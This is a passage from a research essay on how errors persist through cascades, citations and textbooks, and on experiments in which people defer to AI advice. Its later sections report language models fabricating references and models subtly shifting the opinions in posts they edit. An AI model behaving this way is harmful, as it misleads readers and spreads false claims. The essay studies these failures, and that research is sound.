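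Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), tested how widely Zollman's result, that scientists can be more reliable when they share less, holds. They found that it appears only when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods differ very slightly or each scientist can run only a few trials. When the evidence is clearer, sharing everything is just as reliable and much faster. Zollman's result is therefore less relevant to anatomy, where the facts about the jaw were plain and more communication would have helped, than to early tests of a treatment with a small effect.

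### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. The experimenters secretly picked an urn. Six students took turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately and putting it back, then announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned money if they were right. A draw pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time.

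In 56 rounds of this version, the early announcements favoured one answer strongly enough to make copying rational. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, some of them on the wrong answer. The students therefore behaved much as the theory predicted, but a line of six people is too short to show how long a cascade lasts.

In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had people choose one after another, in sequences of 20 and 40. In theory, cascades should have started early and lasted to the end. Instead they kept forming and collapsing, and when one cascade replaced another, the change was usually from the wrong answer to the right one.

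Goeree and colleagues explain that people make mistakes, and make more of them when they have little to lose. In the cascade at odds of 5 to 2, someone with a contrary signal has only a 56% chance of being right if they conform, so they lose little by breaking away. Someone whose signal agrees with the cascade has an 83% chance, and so has much more to lose. Most people who break away will therefore have contrary signals, and the people behind them can learn from their choices. The experiment also showed that people give their own signals more weight than they should.

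Georg Weizsäcker found the same tendency when he combined the data from 13 experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). When the evidence favoured copying others over following their own signal, people failed to copy in most cases. On average they gave up their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel later analysed more data with a modified method. They confirmed the tendency but found it weaker, according to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026).

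This stubbornness costs individuals money but protects the group, because it keeps private signals visible. In the example without an adviser, a contrary signal leaves odds of only 5 to 4 in favour of the crowd, so the average person in Weizsäcker's data would not join the cascade. With the 90% adviser, the odds are 9 to 2, and the same person would join. By this measure, people's usual stubbornness stops protecting the group once the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. The threshold comes from games in which people watched their peers, so studies of AI advice have to test whether it applies to other advisers.

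Rewards for agreement can also overcome stubbornness. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others. That version produced substantial cascades, and it resembles the Chinese civil examinations more closely than the original game does.

Most of these experiments used students, but professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade also followed other people's wrong choices over their own signals in an experiment that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) cited in an earlier version of their review.

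Agranov and colleagues tested whether imitation still does harm when everyone can see all the evidence. Their 606 participants guessed whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Each game had 20 rounds, and each player saw a new draw after every guess. In one version, groups of eight saw everyone's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's guesses. The guesses contained no extra information about the urn, so perfect reasoners would have done equally well in both.

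The players who saw others' guesses were right about 5% more often. They mostly copied when the draws were nearly balanced and a counting mistake was easy to make. Then they chose the colour with more draws 79% of the time, compared with 73% for players who saw only the draws. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, they followed the draws whatever the others had guessed. Galileo's philosopher, by contrast, set aside a clear observation. But the players had no revered author to contradict and earned nothing by agreeing with each other.

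In another version, players saw their own draws and other people's guesses, but not their draws. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When the draws were also public, the larger groups did better. A community may therefore gain little from having more experts if they publish only their conclusions.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied copying on a much larger scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each belonged to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song.

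Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still set some limits, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. The experiment shows that early luck can lead the same community to different favourites, which historians cannot test because they have only one history to study. But liking a song is a matter of taste, so downloading an average one is not an error in the way that believing in a non-existent blood vessel is.

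In a second study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts came closer to creating a false belief by turning the popularity ranking upside down and showing it to new participants as if it were real. Most songs then gained or lost downloads in line with their false rank. Over time, however, the very best songs recovered, because anyone could check the ranking by listening to a song for a few minutes and enough people did.

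## Errors passed on by citations and textbooks in modern science

People in Salganik and Watts's experiment could check a false ranking by playing a song. A scientist who reads that a protein damages muscle cannot check the claim so easily, and will usually cite the paper that reported it. Modern science has few authors with Galen's standing, but a claim can gain similar authority if enough papers repeat it. Because papers list their references, researchers can count these repetitions and trace them to their source.

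### A protein in diseased muscle

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the Boston neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg found 242 English-language papers that addressed the claim, linked by 675 citations.

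Ten early papers reported original data on the claim that amyloid injures muscle. Four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four received more than nine in ten of the citations. Later authors left out the six critical papers without arguing against them. Most of the papers that spread the claim contained no data on it, and some cited a hypothesis as fact. One paper would suggest that amyloid might injure muscle, and a later one would cite it as having shown that amyloid does, although nobody had done a new experiment.

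Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations that supported the claim, but that many chains can come from very little evidence. Suppose two papers report an experiment, two later papers each cite both of them, and the pattern continues until there are ten pairs. These 20 papers contain 36 citations but 1,024 different chains from the newest papers to the oldest, and only the first two papers have any data.

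Greenberg worked on the disease and doubted the claim, so his study shows how citations can distort the evidence but not how often they do. Specialists were still arguing about amyloid's role years later. In *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) held that inflammation comes first. To remedy citation distortion, *Micropublications* proposes a format that links each claim to the data and methods behind it.

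### Five sentences about opioids

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received opioids, and reported only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months.

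*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), by Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues, reported that the letter had been cited 608 times, while eleven other letters from the same journal and period had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers examined how each citing publication used the letter. They found that 72% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

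According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Leung and colleagues believed that these citations had contributed to the North American opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears of addiction. That is plausible, but a citation count cannot show how many doctors prescribed differently because of the letter. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker connects the episode with faulty reasoning and cognitive bias. Commercial interest probably mattered too, since The Washington Times (2017) notes that citations rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Porter and Jick had reported nothing false about their own patients, but writers who cited them wrongly applied their figures to everyone else.

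### Copied misprints

The whole letter takes less than a minute to read, but some of the people who cited it may not have read it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations of other papers to estimate how many citing authors had read the papers they cited. If two authors give the same wrong page number, one probably copied the other's reference or both copied a third. Philologists use shared copying errors in the same way to work out how manuscripts are related.

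In their model, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper. With probability *R* the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference, including any misprint. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*. After *N* citations, the expected number of distinct misprints is *D* = *NM*. Copying multiplies some of them, so the total number of misprinted citations settles at *T* = *NM*/(*R* + *M* − *MR*). Eliminating *M* gives

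*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*).

Simkin and Roychowdhury applied this to a famous 1973 physics paper with 4,300 citations. They found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 distinct misprints, which gives *R* ≈ 0.22. Allowing for the likelihood that the first citation was correct lowers *R* to 0.17. They concluded that only about 20% of the people who cited the paper had read it.

They argued that identical misprints almost never arise by chance, because a four-digit page number can go wrong in 10,000 ways. But there are only 36 ways to get a single digit wrong, so a few of the repeats may have been independent slips. Copying must still explain most of the repeats, because if 196 misprints were spread evenly over 36 possibilities, each would appear five or six times, and one appeared 78 times.

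The conclusion about reading is weaker, because someone who studied the paper carefully but later copied the reference from a colleague's list would count as a non-reader, while someone who took it from a reliable database without opening the paper would count as a reader. In a fuller study of twelve papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss copied citations instead, for which misprints are better evidence.

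Citation counts also don't show why an author cited a paper. A scientist may cite work to rely on it, to attack it or to satisfy a peer reviewer, and each citation adds one to the total. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* offers a vocabulary for labelling citations by type. Without such labels, somebody has to read the citing passages, as Leung's reviewers did, and even then can only guess whether the author believed what they wrote.

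### Forty-eight chromosomes

The biologists who gave the human chromosome number as 48 had examined the chromosomes themselves. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* reports that late nineteenth-century estimates ranged from 16 to 38, with 24 the most popular. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in the testis and 48 in the ovary. Theophilus Painter then found the male Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and concluded that both sexes had 48. Their results now seemed to confirm each other, and students learned the number from textbooks before they had counted any chromosomes themselves.

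Hsu's counts from 1952 suggest why the accepted number of 48 chromosomes persisted even after slides improved. He found 48 in nearly three-quarters of his spleen cells and in all four of the skin cells he examined, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*. The other spleen cells ranged from 44 to 49. If he had been making random mistakes about a true number of 46, that should have been his most common result, and 47 should have been more common than 48. Cells that burst on the slide also lose chromosomes, which would make counts too low. A large peak at exactly the accepted number looks much more like the effect of expectation. When chromosomes overlap, an observer has to decide whether a shape is one or two, and someone who believes the answer is 48 can keep revising those decisions until the total matches.

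Hsu had earned his doctorate at the University of Texas when Painter was its president. The connection is easy to overstate, since biologists everywhere accepted the count of 48 chromosomes and nothing suggests that Painter pressured anyone.

*The reversal of human phylogeny* lists three techniques behind Tjio and Levan's count of 46 human chromosomes: cultured cells, a salt solution and the drug colchicine. Hsu already had the first two but not colchicine. Two British biologists confirmed the new number within months of its publication, and nobody's reputation or livelihood depended on defending the old count of 48.

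The correction soon proved useful. In 1958 the French paediatrician Jérôme Lejeune found an extra chromosome in children with Down syndrome, as *Jérôme Lejeune (1926-1994)* recounts. They have 47 chromosomes instead of the usual 46. If biologists had still believed that the normal number was 48, a count of 47 would have suggested that these children had one too few.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped to find "hidden variables", additional properties of a particle that would determine each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that nobody could add such variables without giving up quantum mechanics in its existing form.

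His argument assumed that the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. This is obvious for quantities that can be measured together, but some quantum quantities, such as an electron's horizontal and vertical spins, cannot be. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. The sum of the horizontal and vertical spins needs a separate measurement along the diagonal, and its value is always √2 or −√2.

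Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results for a single electron. In a group of electrons with the same hidden variables, every average is the fixed result. Von Neumann's assumption then requires √2 or −√2 to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Such a sum can only be 2, 0 or −2, so hidden variables are impossible under his assumption.

But a hidden-variable theory only has to give the right averages for the mixed groups of electrons that physicists can prepare. For example, if a group's horizontal spin is always +1, its vertical spin is +1 or −1 equally often, so it averages 0. The diagonal measurement gives √2 about 85% of the time and −√2 about 15% of the time, which averages 1. The averages add up (1 + 0 = 1), even though the three values don't add up for any individual electron.

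Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, published this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption", as translated in *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018). According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years and went on citing the proof. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that worked. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022) reports that for some time afterwards nobody could explain how the proof and Bohm's counterexample could both be correct. Physicists took notice when John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, made the same objection in 1966.

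Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, disputes much of this story. He points out that von Neumann claimed to rule out only those hidden-variable theories that represent physical quantities as quantum mechanics does, by mathematical objects called operators, with the same relations between them. Bohm's theory, consistent with this claim, does not represent them that way. Dieks also argues that von Neumann used additivity to define the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together, rather than assuming it. *Hidden Variables* (2024) goes further, arguing that von Neumann never offered an impossibility proof and that a mistranslated German word may have helped create the belief that he did.

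Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann could have defined the sum another way, through the operators. On that definition, additivity is a real assumption, and one can drop it for the hidden groups without changing anything physicists observe. They note that von Neumann blamed his other assumptions and never considered dropping this one.

Nobody in this dispute thinks von Neumann made an algebraic mistake. Dieks is right that von Neumann's conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests. Mermin and Schack are more convincing about the gap in the argument, because von Neumann wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" if a non-statistical description were possible, and the electron example shows that this does not follow.

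It is less clear that von Neumann's reputation kept physicists from seeing this. Dieks found that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read an essay Hermann wrote in 1933. Von Weizsäcker answered that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, but that there were strong physical reasons against them. Hermann came to agree that physicists need not look for them. Her criticism appeared in an obscure philosophical series, and the summary she wrote for a well-known science journal did not mention von Neumann.

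Louis de Broglie is a better example of deference. He had proposed a theory like Bohm's in the 1920s and abandoned it after other physicists objected. In 1953, after Bohm had revived the idea, de Broglie admitted that he had thought von Neumann's theorem more general than it was. He had given up his theory before von Neumann's book appeared, so the theorem cannot have been the reason, but it may have kept him from returning to it. The von Neumann case meets the three-part test only weakly. A refutation was in print, but few physicists had read it, and many who rejected hidden variables had other reasons.

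### Retracted papers

Journals can now publicly withdraw a paper, which no medieval university could do with a commentary. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many. This relative fall of nearly two-thirds was a far quicker correction than Galen's readers made.

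Citations made after a paper's retraction rarely mention it. In a 2021 study that Mohasel Arjomandi cites, Hsiao and Schneider found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a biomedical paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers and found that editors had added 237 of them after the retraction without a proper warning.

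Papers are still cited after they are retracted, and a few receive a large share of those citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of retracted papers and found 397 in a citation database. Of these, 53% had at least one citation dated a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, but one paper had 637 of the 2,210 total. Citing a retracted paper does not necessarily mean relying on it. Gracia tried to classify how later works had used the papers, but the classification failed the study's accuracy check.

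Mohasel Arjomandi also tested whether papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted later. Among 10.5 million biomedical papers, 0.035% of those with no retracted reference were later retracted, compared with 0.27% of those with one. But 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work, so an editor who checked only for retracted references would miss most of them.

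### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. Some references had always gone unmatched because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase over the rate before language models became common. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025.

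Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and identified individual fabricated references, in a study published in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

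Both studies found an increase in invented references, but they differ on the scale. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's team found 4,046 over the whole period, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 in biomedical papers for August 2025 alone. The Topaz team's method probably explains much of the gap. According to Practical Neurology, their audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fakes it had missed. The audit also could not establish that AI caused the increase, though Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use.

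Expert reviewers often miss invented references. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after three to five researchers reviewed each one. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints, which are posted before journal review, with their published versions and found that about 85% of the invented references were still there.

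An invented reference stops a reader from checking the sentence it supports, even if that sentence is true. It may also make the sentence seem more authoritative. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references named real people, those people had published 69% more papers than the people named in comparable genuine references. Claude Clerselier borrowed authority in a similar way, but deliberately, when he put Descartes's name on a letter he had written himself.

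### Does correction keep pace?

Hu, who works on research integrity for the publisher Taylor & Francis, argues that errors now spread faster than corrections. One of his examples is a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 publications had still cited it favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Hu uses "synthetic consensus" to mean agreement that comes from repetition instead of independent tests. He discloses that he leads some of the efforts to fix the problem.

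Correction has sped up as well. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 13,210 papers retracted in 2023, more than in any earlier year. But the increase partly reflects a surge in fraudulent papers, so journals may not be catching a larger share of errors.

Journals have been slow to correct papers that cite invented references. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction by the time of the audit, though many were recent and journals take time to act. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a commentary in *PNAS* whose authors used an AI tool to format their references and did not check the results. Most of the references did not exist, and the journal took nine months to retract the commentary. Journals could check for invented references before publication, since looking up a title takes seconds.

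Corrections also have to reach the language models that people now consult for answers. Gracia estimated that one collection of scientific papers used to train these models contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that it includes no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. One AI model did almost all the reading for the study, so these figures need an independent check. Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected wording of passages of EU law. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

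## Studies of people deferring to AI

Language models learn partly from the people who use them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this creates a loop in which a model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns it again from people who are now surer of it. They predict that a population in such a loop will eventually settle on false beliefs and find them hard to give up.

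### The lock-in hypothesis

In one mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate a number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement with some random error and combines all their measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms its estimate from the users' opinions, but the users treat it as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier measurements again.

Let λ₁ be the fraction of a user's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ the fraction of the AI's confidence that each user accepts. With *n* users, each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by *n*λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence loses weight and new measurements lead everyone to the right number. If it is above 1, the weight of the repeated evidence grows exponentially, the earliest measurements outweigh all the later ones, and everyone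 becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, this happens if both fractions are above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

The group here stays wrong even though new evidence arrives in every round, whereas in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, none arrives after the first.

The proof does not show how wrong the final number will be. If the product is 1.1, the equations make the final estimate about as accurate as an average of 42 rounds of everyone's measurements, which would be very accurate for 100 users. The loop is more dangerous when everyone starts with the same mistake, as students of one textbook might, because it preserves that mistake too. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, or abilities that an AI did not learn from people, could move a group back towards the truth.

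One simulation used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that could see everyone's opinions and summarise them. Opinions converged on all four topics, and ended near one extreme or the other. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and never received any outside evidence. The topics also had no agreed right answer, so the simulation can't show whether the group converged on an error.

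The chat logs came from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In the main analysis, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

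These results are suggestive at best. The researchers say something else may have changed around the time of an update. What people type into a chatbot also depends on what they use it for, and someone may stop asking about religion without changing their beliefs.

### Experiments with wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong.

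Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The 14-percentage-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

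Access to the chatbot still helped on average. By these figures, the chatbot would raise a person's accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time. But access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could answer or decline to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In some versions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

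| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money | AI, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Prepared AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers to people who had none. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

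When people say "I don't know", others learn that a question is still open. If they give the AI's answer instead, anyone counting opinions will mistake their ignorance for agreement. Something similar happened when Vesalius showed his students a sheep's head, although the study participants may not have realised they were hiding anything.

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than people would normally expect. The researchers tried several leading models, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

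### Expertise, incentives and explanations

Experts seem to resist wrong AI advice somewhat better than non-experts. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public recruited online, on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups did not differ significantly. A bad argument may make experts more likely to accept a wrong conclusion, but one comparison is weak evidence for this.

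In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, with 485 participants, the scores made no clear difference. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

Incentives and feedback helped more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Since participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Money alone had a smaller effect on the film questions, raising correct answers from 11% to 16% in the version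 with reminders.

Other researchers have changed how the AI presents its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Another method split each question into smaller tasks and hid the model's answer. People then showed no sign of relying too much on the model, but when the model was right they got no benefit from it and scored 25 points lower than people who saw its answers.

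Prompts that make people stop and think can also reduce overreliance, though *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that users often find them annoying or hard to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared such prompts and found that people missed the fewest AI errors with one called "Assumptions" and the most with one called "WhatIf". The difference was small, and no other pair of prompts differed significantly.

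People who have relied on AI for some time may find it harder to stop. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who had stopped evaluating what the AI produced. When two of them got stuck, they turned to it even more instead of repairing their own understanding. The study is based on self-reports from a small number of students, so it can't show how common this is.

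### Whether users of the same models converge

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that different AI systems often have similar faults. If the faults differed, the errors of people consulting different systems might partly cancel out. The researchers asked nine models from five families to improve social media posts on disputed subjects while keeping the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same directions. One of Google's models, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The researchers suggest that the models resemble one another because their training texts overlap.

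They also worked out what happens when people read one another's edited posts. Suppose that everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and that the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit changes 0.5 to 0.55. Now let people repeatedly form a new opinion by giving 20% weight to their original view and 80% to the posts they read. The average opinion *x* settles where

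*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1), so *x* ≈ 0.64.

A shift of 0.05 has almost tripled. The figures in this example are invented, and real readers may be harder to persuade. The researchers measured how models edit posts, but did not test whether reading the edited posts changed anyone's mind.

There is better evidence that people's writing converges. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) cite controlled studies in which AI help improved individual stories or ideas but made people's work more alike. They also cite evidence that words typical of language models have spread into academic papers and podcasts, though people can pick up a word without adopting a belief. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that most studies of people seeking advice from AI record intentions or reported use, and seldom observe whether people rely on that advice in important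 decisions.

### Models trained only on old texts

An AI could also preserve an error by deferring to its own sources. Gracia found that models often prefer an original text to its unlabelled correction, which gives some reason for concern.

A more direct test would train a model only on texts from before a discovery, then show it the evidence for that discovery. Asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past is not enough, because it still draws on later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Researchers have therefore begun to train models on old texts alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one trained on English texts published before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained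 on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts. Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and had some information about the Second World War, probably from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their texts more strictly. They tested their model on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it predicted those of events after 1913 less well. This suggests that the cut-off mostly worked, but it does not show how the model responds to evidence that contradicts its training texts.

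*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on texts written before 1900 and then trained further to explain why nineteenth-century physics cannot account for results such as radioactive decay. Because the model was trained to find fault with that physics, its answers can't show whether it would have done so unprompted.

The human chromosome count would make a good test. Biologists had accepted 48 by the date talkie's training texts end, so researchers could show the model Tjio and Levan's counts of 46 and see whether it changed its answer or attributed the difference to faulty slides.

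### Replacing reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons once a more reliable source has given a verdict. The track-record argument favours preemption, which means letting the verdict replace those reasons. Lange defends a "total evidence" view, in which the person weighs the verdict along with their own reasons, however heavily it counts.

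Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the source is an AI. Because the AI is usually right, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. People who have learned to trust a bad authority may find it hard to notice their mistake, and an AI gives fewer of the clues, such as hesitation, that would help them. If the AI gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who adopts it gives up their own understanding of the case without gaining a new one.

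The two views often lead to the same answer. In the earlier example of an adviser who is right 90% of the time, someone who weighs everything, including their own contrary evidence, is still 82% confident in the adviser and so agrees with it. Under Lange's own rule, people should also defer unless they have a specific reason not to. But someone who weighs the evidence still has a doubt to report, unlike someone who has replaced their reasons. Weighing is therefore better for a community that needs to discover its adviser's mistakes, as long as people mention their doubts.

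The experiments give some reason to doubt that people weigh AI advice well. The AI's wrong answers to the film questions made people more confident, although an answer that conflicts with what someone half remembers should make them less sure.

### From an afternoon to several centuries

Participants in an experiment can give an AI's answer without believing it. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) set three conditions for saying that someone has let an AI form a belief for them. The person must hold the belief because of what the AI produced, reason or act on it, and keep doing so at other times and in other situations. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The puzzle and film experiments bear on the first two conditions but don't test the third, because each participant answered only six or seven questions.

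A lasting belief is an entrenched error only if it survives contrary evidence. The historical errors also passed to people who had never met those who first made them. WildChat covers only a year, while descriptions of human anatomy included Galen's mistaken net of blood vessels for well over a thousand years.

The experiments could also make correction look too easy. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants learned within moments that an answer was wrong, whereas the largest errors in the tables for Mars appeared for a few weeks every 32 years. But Galen's books stayed much the same for centuries, while OpenAI replaced the models behind WildChat several times in a year. Any replacement might have dropped an old error or introduced a new one. To find an entrenched error, researchers would have to choose a mistake that many models share, publish the evidence against it, and check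 whether later models and new students still repeated it.

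## Which means of correction would survive routine deference to AI

Suppose most people in a field ask an AI system first and adopt its answer by default, and its answer to some question is wrong. Nobody knows how close any field is to this. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term "delegation" to AI only for cases where someone uses its output in a consequential decision with little checking, and they find too little evidence to say how common that is.

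In the historical cases, a correction needed someone with private evidence, a motive to pursue it, a channel for reporting it and an audience able to judge it. Any forecast of whether these conditions would survive routine deference to AI is inference rather than historical evidence, because nobody has yet observed a community defer to AI for decades.

### Six means of correction

Berengario could look for the net under the brain because he had heads to dissect, a printer, and readers who could dissect heads of their own. Routine deference to AI would take none of these away, but it would weaken the motive to look, and a more accurate AI would weaken it further. The table shows by how much in a simple model where everyone consults the same adviser. The second column gives the most a self-interested person would pay for a decisive test, as a share of the value of a right answer. The third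 gives the average number of reports needed to make a wrong answer appear less likely than not, assuming that people report private signals that are right two-thirds of the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Highest price worth paying for a test | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 12 |
| 99% | 1% | 21 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 30 |

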